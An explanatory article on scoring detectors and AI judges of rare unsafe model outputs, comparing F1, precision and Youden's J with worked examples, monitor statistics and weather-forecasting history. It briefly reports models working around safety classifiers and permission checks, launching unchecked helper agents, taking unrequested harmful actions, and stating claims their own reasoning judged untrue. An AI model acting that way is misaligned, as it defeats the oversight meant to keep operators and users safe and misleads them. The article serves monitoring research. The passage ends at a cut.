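# F-score or Youden's J for detectors of rare unsafe model outputs

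## Detectors, error rates and the share of outputs that are unsafe

A detector of unsafe outputs is a program that checks what an AI model writes or does and flags items that look unsafe, such as instructions for making a weapon or a command that would delete a company's database. AI developers run detectors on chatbots and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Every detector misses some unsafe outputs and flags some safe ones. People who choose or publish a detector usually want one number that covers both kinds of mistake. Two common choices are the F-score, which comes from research on document search, and Youden's J, which comes from medical testing. When unsafe outputs are rare, as they are in ordinary use, the two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector.

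Most detectors are classifiers, prompted models or probes. A classifier is a model, often a small one, trained on labelled examples to score how likely an item is to be unsafe. A prompted model is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to read an item and return a verdict. A probe is usually simpler than either, sometimes just a weighted sum, and takes as input the monitored model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its answer) instead of the finished text.

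If a detector produces a score, someone must choose a threshold above which items are flagged. A lower threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more safe ones. Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates, called an operating point, and a single published figure such as an F-score usually describes just one.

What happens after a detector flags an output varies. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each command before it runs and blocks those it flags. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its employees' coding agents sends alerts to safety and security staff, who review the conversation afterward.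 Researchers also run detectors over a sample of outputs to count the flags, without acting on individual ones. A detector used this way is called a judge, and a judge can also be a person.

### One detector on a million outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe. Together these outputs are the deployment stream, meaning everything the model produces in real use. A detector flags 90% of the unsafe outputs and 1% of the safe ones. Every output then falls into one of four cells:

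| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 catches (true positives) | 9,990 false alarms (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 misses (false negatives) | 989,010 correct passes (true negatives) | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts.

| Score | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | unsafe items ÷ all items | 0.001 |
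| Recall (T) | catches ÷ unsafe items | 0.90 |
| False positive rate (F) | false alarms ÷ safe items | 0.01 |
| Flag rate | flagged items ÷ all items | 0.011 |
| Precision (P) | catches ÷ flagged items | 0.083 |
| F1 | 2PT ÷ (P + T) | 0.151 |
| Youden's J | T − F | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | (J + 1) ÷ 2 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood ratio | T ÷ F | 90 |

The base rate is also called prevalence, recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, and J is also called informedness. Medical writers often report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate and is 0.99 here.

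F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (T). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so the example detector, with precision 0.083 and recall 0.90, has an F1 of 0.151, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.49. F-beta, (1 + β²)PT ÷ (β²P + T), generalizes F1 by weighting recall beta times as much as precision. With beta at 2, the example detector scores 0.302.

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags at random, since random flagging flags the same share of safe and unsafe items. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe. Those odds are 1 to 999 before the flag and 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, after it.

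Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is of little use here because a detector that never flags anything scores 0.999, higher than the example detector's 0.990.

So the same detector has a J of 0.89, close to the maximum, and a very low F1 of 0.151. Recall and the false positive rate are each a share of one class, so J doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the classes. Precision does, because it is calculated from counts in both. Here the safe class is 999 times as large as the unsafe class, so false alarms on 1% of it outnumber catches of 90% of the unsafe class by about eleven to one. On a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe outputs, the same error rates would give 900 catches and only 10 false alarms. Precision would be 0.989 and F1 would be 0.942, with J still at 0.89. A developer could therefore report an F1 of 0.94 from that test set while a reviewer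 of the same product finds that eleven in every twelve alerts are false.

This comparison assumes that the two error rates are the same on the test set and in the stream, but they may differ. The false positive rate depends heavily on how many items are hard negatives, which are safe items that closely resemble unsafe ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a murder in a novel. A test set full of them will produce a higher false positive rate than ordinary traffic does.

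### How rare unsafe outputs are

One unsafe output in a thousand is a realistic rate for a fairly common kind of failure. The most detailed published rates come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. Disallowed sexual content appeared in 110.2 of every 100,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model), or about one in a thousand. Harassment appeared in 63.4 and unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7. The most frequent failure, at 322.3, was stating something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicated it was untrue.

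At the self-harm rate, a million replies would contain 37 unsafe ones. The example detector would catch about 33 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one in 300 flagged replies would be unsafe.

These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. The labels came from a judge, GPT-5 Thinking with written grading instructions, so the rates are flag rates and reflect any mistakes the judge made.

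Failure rates on safety tests are far higher than in production because developers build the tests to be hard. On OpenAI's harassment test prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer 21% of the time. That is about 330 times the rate in production. In a later system card, the safety document released with a model, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. Anyone who tests a detector on outputs from prompts like these is using a base rate hundreds of times too high.

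For agents, the published figures are lower still, though less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases from internal use in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). Anthropic gave the same bound for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get around classifiers and network restrictions. Both figures include only what the monitoring caught.

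In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of flagged sessions in which the classifier approved actions. Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all these sessions for review, so the percentages are closer to precisions than to base rates and do not show how common such harm is across all sessions.

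The choice of unit matters even without any such filtering. If each of the 20 actions in a session has an independent one in a thousand chance of being unsafe, about 2% of sessions contain an unsafe action. False alarms add up in the same way. With a false positive rate of 1% per action, about 18% of entirely safe sessions would include at least one. Real failures probably cluster in particular sessions and with particular users, so evaluators cannot simply convert a rate per message into a rate per session or per user. They have to measure the rate in the unit that the detector flags.

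Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, showed how much base rates can change the reading of a test result. Safety benchmarks commonly report how often a model refuses harmful requests in each category, as though users made every kind of request equally often. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and calculated, for each category:

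estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

The shares came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 80.6% of its sexual ones. Self-harm made up 0.05% of WildChat queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplied out, that is one failure in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 87 for sexual content, a gap of roughly a thousandfold between two refusal rates that differ by 17 percentage points. (The paper's main text swaps some figures for sexual content and violence; these follow its appendix.)

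The estimate is rough because it assumes that a model fails as often on ordinary requests as on benchmark prompts, and it counts every answer that is not a refusal as a failure. Yu and colleagues use it to show the size of the effect, not to give precise risk figures.

WildChat can also give a very different base rate, depending on what one counts. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, applied two toxicity classifiers to users' prompts as well as the chatbot's responses. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), 121,097 of 602,365 English conversations, or 20%, fall into the "flagged-or-toxic" group. One flagged turn puts a whole conversation in that group, even if the user wrote it and the model declined, so 20% would be a poor base rate for a detector of unsafe model outputs. It is about sixty times the highest per-reply rate that OpenAI found for any single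 category.

### What the scores are for

One use of a detector's score is to choose between two detectors, or two versions of the same one. For this purpose, the score should reflect the detectors and not the mix of items in the test set. Anthropic's study compared human testers with a classifier. It inserted one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, who had to approve or reject commands as they came up. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. These figures measure recall, and a detector that blocked everything would score 100%, so a full comparison also needs the false positive rates of the testers and the classifier on safe commands.

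Running an alert queue is a different problem because reviewers have limited time. If each of the 10,890 flags in the example takes five minutes to check, reviewers need about 900 hours to find 900 unsafe outputs. The person in charge needs to know how many flags arrive, how many are correct and how many unsafe outputs never reach the queue.

OpenAI's internal monitor suggests how low the false positive rate must be to keep the review queue manageable. Over five months and tens of millions of coding trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task), about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the system. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, and since false alarms cannot outnumber alerts, the false positive rate at that severity was also no more than about 0.01%. The detector in the example has a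 rate a hundred times higher and would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms on the same trajectories. IT Brief Australia reports OpenAI as saying that the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is encouraging but covers only the problems that somebody noticed.

The remaining purpose is to measure how often a behaviour occurs, for instance to forecast how a new model will behave or to check whether a fix has worked. The flag rate is a poor estimate of this frequency in the example, because it is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. It would also barely fall if the model improved. If the developer halved the number of unsafe outputs to 500, flags would fall only from 10,890 to 10,445, or about 4%.

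A judge therefore needs a false positive rate well below the rate of unsafe outputs it is measuring. OpenAI's self-harm figure is 3.7 per 100,000 turns, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 27,000 would produce that figure even if no reply were unsafe. Williams and colleagues used judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but acknowledge that these may still be imperfect.

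Sample size sets another limit, even for a perfect judge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the floor for its method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) uses samples of about 100,000 conversations, in which a single case is a rate of 0.001%. For a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case, the behaviour has to occur at a rate of about 0.003%, or 30 in a million. Finding no cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to that level.

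## Why Youden's J does not change with the base rate, and what it measures

The table of outcomes shows how the class sizes cancel out of Youden's J. Call the four counts a (catches), b (false alarms), c (misses) and d (correct passes). Then:

J = a ÷ (a + c) − b ÷ (b + d) = (ad − bc) ÷ [(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose the stream contains k times as many safe outputs, and the detector still flags the same share of them. False alarms go from b to kb and correct passes from d to kd. The top of the fraction becomes k(ad − bc), the bottom becomes k(a + c)(b + d), and k cancels. Multiplying the unsafe outputs also leaves J unchanged, since a and c grow by the same factor.

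The example detector therefore keeps its J of 0.89 at any base rate, assuming its two error rates stay the same. This assumption does not follow from the algebra.

J also stays the same if the two classes swap roles. As a detector of safe outputs, the example detector finds 99% of them and wrongly labels 10% of unsafe outputs as safe, so J is still 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89.

Researchers often plot recall (T) against the false positive rate (F), with recall on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point, and the points for all thresholds form the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A detector that flags a random 30% of outputs sits at 0.3 on both axes, so random flagging lands on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. J is the height of a detector's point above that diagonal. Powers (2020) notes in *Evaluation* that the area under the two lines joining the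 point to the ends of the diagonal is (T − F + 1) ÷ 2, which is balanced accuracy.

*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* gives another interpretation of J. If one unsafe and one safe output are drawn at random, J is the probability that the detector classifies both correctly minus the probability that it classifies both incorrectly. For the example detector, that is 0.90 × 0.99 − 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.89.

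Points at the same height above the diagonal have the same J, though they can describe very different detectors. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 has a J of 0.89, and so does one with a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90 for the first detector and 9.9 for the second, so J alone does not determine how much a flag should raise suspicion of an output.

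### From tornado forecasts to medical tests

The score is older than Youden. It comes from an argument about rare events that Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pieced together from the original papers. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each forecast called conditions in a district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Pooled over three months, the results were:

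| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published monthly counts rather than this table, but the counts add up to it apart from two errors in the row totals. Finley printed 549 instead of 540 for one set of May forecasts, which Murphy corrected. Murphy's reprint has 774 for March, where the parts sum to 771.

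Overall, 96.6% of Finley's tornado forecasts were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. He proposed dividing the correct tornado forecasts by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28 ÷ 123, or 0.228. This ratio always ranks forecasters of the same events in the same order as F1 does (Finley's F1 is 0.371). Gilbert also saw that the ratio is flawed because its value depends on whether the event is common or rare. For Finley's forecasts of "no tornado", the common event, the same ratio is 0.966.

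The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce replied in *Science* that November with a short paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce treated a forecasting record as a mixture. An infallible forecaster makes a share i of the predictions, and someone who knows nothing makes the rest, calling a tornado at random with probability g. When a tornado does come, the infallible forecaster always predicts it and the guesser does so with probability g. When no tornado comes, only the guesser raises false alarms. In the notation used for detectors:

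T = i + (1 − i)g

F = (1 − i)g

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i = T − F, which is J. Finley's recall was 28 ÷ 51, or 0.549, and the false positive rate was 72 ÷ 2,752, or 0.026, so i is 0.523. Finley therefore did as well as someone who knew the outcome 52% of the time and otherwise predicted a tornado at random about once in 18 times. Someone who always says "no tornado" has a recall and a false positive rate of zero, so their J is zero, even though they are right 98.2% of the time.

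Peirce's formula didn't stay well known. Murphy describes later meteorologists who arrived at the same score, or a very similar one, and gave it new names. Forecasters now call it the Peirce skill score, the Hanssen–Kuipers score or the true skill statistic.

The statistician W. J. Youden introduced J to medicine in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950). He wanted an objective way to rate tests and to decide whether two of them really differ in how well they separate sick people from healthy ones. A score that ignores the base rate suits that purpose because researchers often recruit sick and healthy people separately, so the share of sick people in the study depends on whom they recruited. Similarly, when a developer assembles a test set of safe and unsafe outputs, the share of unsafe ones depends largely on which outputs the developer included.

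The name "informedness" comes from Powers, who defines it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than due to chance. For a yes-or-no detector, this equals Peirce's i. The example detector performs as if it had the correct answer for 89% of outputs and flagged one in eleven of the rest at random. A real detector instead tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of output, such as hard negatives, so the 89% summarizes its performance and is not the share of outputs it can reliably classify.

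Powers explains the idea with a bookmaker who sets fair odds, so that a gambler who only guesses breaks even in the long run. Suppose someone bets on "unsafe" every time the example detector flags an output. At a base rate of one in a thousand, fair odds could pay 1,000 for each correct bet and charge about 1.001 for each wrong one. The 900 catches win 900,000 and the 9,990 false alarms lose 10,000. Over a million outputs, the profit is 0.89 per output, which equals J. At this base rate, one catch therefore offsets 999 false alarms in J.

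Powers wants a score that doesn't depend on the base rate because the base rate belongs to the population, and the person running the experiment doesn't control it. The designer does control how often a detector flags, and can raise recall just by flagging more. An equation in the same paper separates the two effects:

recall = J × (1 − π) + flag rate

J excludes the recall that a detector would get by flagging outputs at random. A detector that flags 40% of outputs at random has a recall of 40% and a J of zero. The example detector has a recall of 0.90 and a J of 0.889. The remaining 0.011 is the recall that random flagging would achieve at the same false positive rate.

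### Why J is close to recall when unsafe outputs are rare

In 1885, soon after the formula appeared, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle objected that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled" (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). AI developers now call that proportion precision, and Finley's was 28%.

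Doswell and others objected in 1990 that Youden's J approaches recall as events become rare. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that this happens because correct forecasts of "no event" come to outnumber everything else in the contingency table.

This may seem to contradict the derivation, since J isn't supposed to depend on the base rate. For fixed error rates it doesn't. What changes is the range of false positive rates that anyone can put up with. If a detector raises m false alarms for every unsafe item in the stream, its false positive rate is:

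F = mπ ÷ (1 − π)

Finley raised 1.4 false alarms per tornado at a base rate of 1.8%, which gave him a false positive rate of 0.026. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a detector can raise ten false alarms for every unsafe output and still have a false positive rate of only 0.01. For any tolerable number of false alarms per unsafe output (m), the false positive rate (F) shrinks towards zero as the base rate (π) does, so J, which is recall minus F, becomes nearly equal to recall.

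In the running example, suppose an engineer reduces the share of safe outputs that the detector wrongly flags from 1% to 0.01%, while recall stays at 0.90. The 0.01% rate is about the upper limit worked out earlier for OpenAI's internal monitor.

| | F = 1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.8999 |
| False alarms per million outputs | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.083 | 0.90 |
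| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 9,000 |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | about 900 hours | about 83 hours |

The change makes a big difference to the people who review the flags, because nine in ten alerts are now correct, up from one in twelve. Yet J has risen by only 0.0099, from 0.89 to 0.90 when rounded to two decimal places. It would have risen by about as much if the engineer had left the false alarms alone and caught ten more of the 1,000 unsafe outputs.

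Ebert and Milne know about this behaviour but defend the score. They argue that it is the only skill score in the forecasting literature that is adequate for rare and severe events such as avalanches, for three reasons. First, it corrects for luck, so every random forecaster scores zero, whereas a random forecaster's F1 changes with the base rate. Second, it checks predictions against events. Precision does the reverse by measuring what share of predictions came true, which they consider backwards because a forecaster's task is to fit the forecast to the weather. Third, when events are rare, it penalises a miss more than a false alarm. In their example, a forecast with one miss and five false alarms scores 0.823, and one with five misses and one false alarm scores 0.498. They accept that this encourages forecasters to predict too many events, but consider it the right bias when a missed avalanche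 can kill.

The correction for luck is also an advantage for detectors. The argument about direction is weaker for them, because a reviewer working through an alert queue starts from the flags and needs to know how many are right. The third reason depends on how rare the events are. Forecasters call an event rare when its base rate is below 5%, and the avalanche data that Ebert and Milne discuss have base rates of 7% and 20%. The published rates for unsafe outputs are tens to thousands of times lower. J already penalizes a miss more than a false alarm at 7%, and the imbalance is far greater at 0.1%. Weather forecasters haven't settled the matter either, and some have designed new scores for rare yes-or-no events, as in *Extremal Dependence Indices*.

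### The case for J when a judge compares models

The case for J is much stronger when nobody acts on individual flags. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) considers developers who want to know which of several models misbehaves most often. The developers run each model on the same prompts, and a judge labels the responses. To choose the judge, they first test the candidates on a golden set, a collection of responses whose correct labels they already know. The paper argues that J is the right score for choosing the judge.

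Their argument starts from what a judge does to a base rate. If a share x of a model's outputs are truly unsafe, the judge flags a share y:

y = T·x + F·(1 − x) = F + J·x

The measured rate is wrong in two ways. It starts from F instead of zero, and it rises with slope J instead of slope one. Now compare two models whose true rates differ by Δx. The starting value F is the same for both, so it drops out:

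Δy = J·Δx

With the example detector as the judge, a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a measured rate of 1.089%, and a model with a true rate of 0.2% has a measured rate of 1.178%. Both figures are far too high, but the gap between them is 0.089 percentage points against a true gap of 0.1, so the judge has preserved 89% of it. A judge that is useless for estimating either rate can therefore still measure the difference fairly well. (It doesn't preserve the ratio. The second model misbehaves twice as often as the first, and the measured rate is only 8% higher.)

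Collot and colleagues also give practical reasons for using J. Golden sets are expensive because people must label them, and rare failures are hard to collect, so the mix of safe and unsafe items usually depends on what the developers could get. Precision and F1 change with that mix. F1 also depends on which class the developers call positive, and it leaves out correct passes. J avoids these problems and needs only yes-or-no labels, so developers can use it for human judges as well as models. For publication, Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which always ranks judges in the same order as J and uses the more familiar scale from 0 to 1.

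Their first worked case comes from a real safety evaluation at a base rate of 8.3%, with 1,000 labelled responses:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches, of 83 unsafe responses | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 safe responses | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Judge B has the higher F1 and accuracy, but Judge A preserves 61% of any true difference between models, against 49% for Judge B. Collot and colleagues conclude that the developers would have chosen the wrong judge if they had relied on F1.

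They then simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. The judges' recall and false positive rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the models' true rates of misbehaviour were between 1% and 50%. Every judge labelled a sample of outputs from every model, and the best judge was the one whose labels put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers also scored the judges on a simulated golden set and checked how often the top scorer was the best judge. This happened 75.2% of the time when they scored by balanced accuracy, 70.7% by the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, 67.5% by accuracy and 61.7% by F1. On average, the share of pairs ordered correctly was 0.033 lower than the best judge's when the judge was chosen by balanced accuracy, and 0.094 lower when it was chosen by F1.

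The paper's main text gives 200 outputs per model and 800 items in the golden set, but its appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. This discrepancy probably doesn't affect the ranking of the scores, since balanced accuracy also did better than the other scores when the researchers varied both sizes from 25 to 51,000.

### The same comparison when the behaviour is rare

The ranges in the simulation matter more than the sample sizes. The simulation draws false positive rates evenly between 0 and 1, so the average judge flags half of all safe outputs. Only one judge in a hundred has a false positive rate below 1%, and about 30 in 100,000 scenarios should include at least two such judges. The models' true rates of misbehavior average about 25%. The simulation therefore contains almost none of the cases that matter for rare failures, where developers choose between judges that seldom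 raise false alarms and apply them to models that seldom misbehave.

The appendix includes a test labelled "very rare", with base rates between 0.5% and 5%, and balanced accuracy performs well in it. But that test changes the mix of items in the golden set, not the models' own rates. It shows that developers can pick a judge using a lopsided golden set, but it doesn't cover comparisons between models that rarely fail.

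Half the simulated judges are also worse than chance, because recall is as likely to fall below the false positive rate as above it. F1 can rank such judges above useful ones. At a base rate of 25%, a judge that flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 95% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.38, while one that flags 25% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.36. Only the second judge provides useful information, and J ranks it higher, at 0.20 against −0.05 for the first. This is a fault in F1, but developers seldom have to choose among judges that are worse than chance, so the simulation probably overstates how much they would lose by using F1.

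The relation Δy = J·Δx describes the average result over infinitely many samples. In a finite sample, the measured rates also vary by chance, and false alarms add to that variation. When the behaviour is rare, this variation can hide the difference between two models even if the judge has a high J.

Suppose developers want to tell a model with a true rate of 0.1% from one with a true rate of 0.2%, and can use either of two judges. The sensitive judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The strict judge has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.001. If y₁ and y₂ are the two measured rates, the number of outputs they need from each model is roughly:

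n = 7.85 × [y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂)] ÷ (J·Δx)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test at the 5% significance level, a common standard in statistics. The part in square brackets is the sampling noise, and it is divided by the square of the measured difference.

| | Sensitive judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.001 |
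| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.699 |
| Measured rate, model at 0.1% | 5.085% | 0.170% |
| Measured rate, model at 0.2% | 5.170% | 0.240% |
| Measured difference, in percentage points | 0.085 | 0.070 |
| Outputs needed per model | about 1,060,000 | about 66,000 |

Detecting the difference takes about 16 times fewer outputs with the strict judge, despite its lower J. With a perfect judge, it would take about 23,500. The measured difference is slightly larger with the sensitive judge, as Collot and colleagues say it should be. But that judge also raises about 50,000 false alarms per million outputs in each of the two sets being compared, and a count of that size varies by a few hundred from one sample to the next by chance. The true difference adds 850 flags per million.

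When a behaviour is rare enough for false alarms to make up most of the flags, the sample needed grows roughly in proportion to F ÷ J². The strict judge's fiftyfold lower false positive rate then reduces the sample far more than its lower J increases it. If the two models show the behaviour at similar rates, the sensitive judge needs the smaller sample once those rates pass about 17%, which is well inside the range that the simulation covered.

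By the same calculation, the paper's Judge A needs only about 2% fewer outputs than its Judge B to compare two models that both misbehave about 8.3% of the time, although Judge A's J is a quarter higher. Below a rate of about 7%, Judge B needs fewer. Another case in the paper, at a base rate of 20%, compares a judge with a recall of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.025 to one with a recall of 0.20 and no false positives. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because its J is 0.225 against 0.20. Yet the second would need about 25% fewer outputs to separate two models with rates near 20%. So the judge with the higher J can be less efficient even where the behaviour is fairly common.

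F1 isn't a safe replacement for J, because its ranking of the judges can change with the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the strict judge has an F1 of 0.52 and the sensitive judge 0.03, so developers who relied on F1 would correctly choose the strict judge. On a golden set that is half unsafe, the strict judge scores 0.82 and the sensitive one 0.92, which would lead them to the wrong choice. Someone who knows T, F and the approximate base rate can calculate the required sample directly, without using J or F1.

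Collot and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They write in their limitations section that balanced accuracy doesn't fully describe a judge's errors, and that a judge with a higher score may have a higher false positive rate or lower precision, which can matter for a particular use. They advise developers to also look at the full table of outcomes and the error rate for each class. This advice is enough to keep developers from wrongly rejecting the strict judge, provided they follow it before they choose and don't treat the two rates as secondary to a ranking by J. But it weakens the paper's main recommendation, because the problem arises in the same task for which the paper proposes J as the deciding score.

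They also state that their argument assumes a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model it compares. This may not hold, because some language models favour text written by themselves or by closely related models. Even a tiny difference in error rates is serious when the behaviour is rare. If the sensitive judge wrongly flags 5.0% of one model's safe outputs and 5.1% of the other's, the gap of 0.1 percentage points is larger than the 0.085 points the judge would measure if the failure rate doubled, and a larger sample will not remove it. The same relative change in the strict judge's false positive rate, from 0.100% to 0.102%, shifts the comparison by only 0.002 points.

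## How precision and the F-score change with the base rate

The counts in the earlier example can be written as formulas that hold for any base rate. In a stream of N outputs, πN are unsafe and (1 − π)N are safe. A detector with recall T and false positive rate F therefore makes πTN catches and raises (1 − π)FN false alarms. Divide the catches by all the flags, and N cancels:

precision = πT ÷ [πT + (1 − π)F]

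The part in brackets is the flag rate. F1 equals twice the number of catches divided by the number of flags plus the number of unsafe outputs, so its formula has one extra π at the bottom:

F1 = 2πT ÷ [π + πT + (1 − π)F]

F-beta puts its weight on that extra π:

F-beta = (1 + β²)πT ÷ [β²π + πT + (1 − π)F]

Here are the results for the running example, a detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01. F2 is F-beta with beta = 2.

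| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F2 | F1 of flagging everything | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.916 | 0.667 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.182 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.476 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.020 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.151 | 0.302 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.0002 | 0.89 |

F1 hardly changes as the base rate falls from 50% to 10%. It then loses about a third of its value by 1% and nearly all of it by 0.01%.

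A detector that flags everything has a recall and a false positive rate of 1, so its F1 is 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the base rate. No detector that flags at random can do better, which makes this the natural baseline for F1, as zero is for J. Because this baseline depends heavily on the base rate, an F1 of 0.60 is worse than flagging everything if half the test set is unsafe, but would be very good at a base rate of one in a thousand. A published F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of the test set.

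Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, calculates that the curve of precision against base rate bends most sharply at a base rate of √F ÷ (√T + √F), which is 9.5% for the example detector. Below this threshold, precision falls by more than one percentage point for each point the base rate drops, and above it by less. The detector's F1 is 0.90 at the threshold and can't exceed 0.95 at any higher base rate, but it falls towards zero as the base rate does. A much stricter detector, with the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, has its threshold at about 1%. OpenAI's highest published rate for a single kind of misbehaviour was about 0.3%, so both detectors would be operating below their thresholds, where precision falls steeply.

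Once the base rate is far below the false positive rate, the false alarms outweigh everything else at the bottom of the F1 formula, and it simplifies to:

F1 ≈ 2πT ÷ F = 2π × likelihood ratio

At a base rate of 0.01%, the approximation gives an F1 of 0.0180 for the example detector, and the exact value is 0.0177. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double F1, to 0.035, while perfect recall at the original false positive rate would raise it only to 0.020. At a base rate of 0.1%, the engineer's cut in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, which barely moved J, raises F1 from 0.15 to 0.90.

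When false alarms make up nearly all the flags, using a larger beta to give recall more weight has almost no effect on how the F-score ranks detectors. F2 is then close to five times precision and F1 is close to twice precision, so both rank detectors in the same order, by likelihood ratio.

### The value of a score and its ranking of detectors

A score can change with the base rate and still rank detectors consistently. Precision does this, as its formula shows when written in odds:

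precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (T ÷ F)

The first factor depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for all detectors running on the same stream. Their ranking by precision therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio, T ÷ F. If one detector has higher precision than another at one base rate, it has higher precision at all of them, provided their error rates stay the same.

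F1 doesn't have this property. Turn its formula upside down and it splits into two parts:

1 ÷ F1 = ½ × [1 + 1 ÷ T + ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (F ÷ T)]

The term 1 ÷ T depends on recall alone, and F ÷ T is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The base rate determines how much weight the likelihood ratio gets. When unsafe outputs are common, recall strongly affects the F-score ranking. As they become rarer, the likelihood ratio increasingly determines the ranking, so the order of two detectors can reverse. This is why the sensitive judge in the earlier comparison had a higher F-score than the strict one when half the test outputs were unsafe, but a much lower one when only 0.1% were. J's values and its ranking of the detectors don't change with the base rate.

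Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, treats stability across base rates as the most important property of a score, arguing that a score which changes with the base rate reflects the data more than the model. Li simulated 156 datasets with different base rates and used 18 scores to evaluate five common kinds of machine learning model, plus one that guessed at random. Scores that depended less on the base rate gave steadier values and rankings. The area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold, was the steadiest.

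That is a fair reason to prefer a stable score when describing a detector in general. The reason is weaker when choosing a detector for a particular stream, because the best detector can depend on the base rate, as it did for the two judges.

### Citation checkers at a 2% base rate

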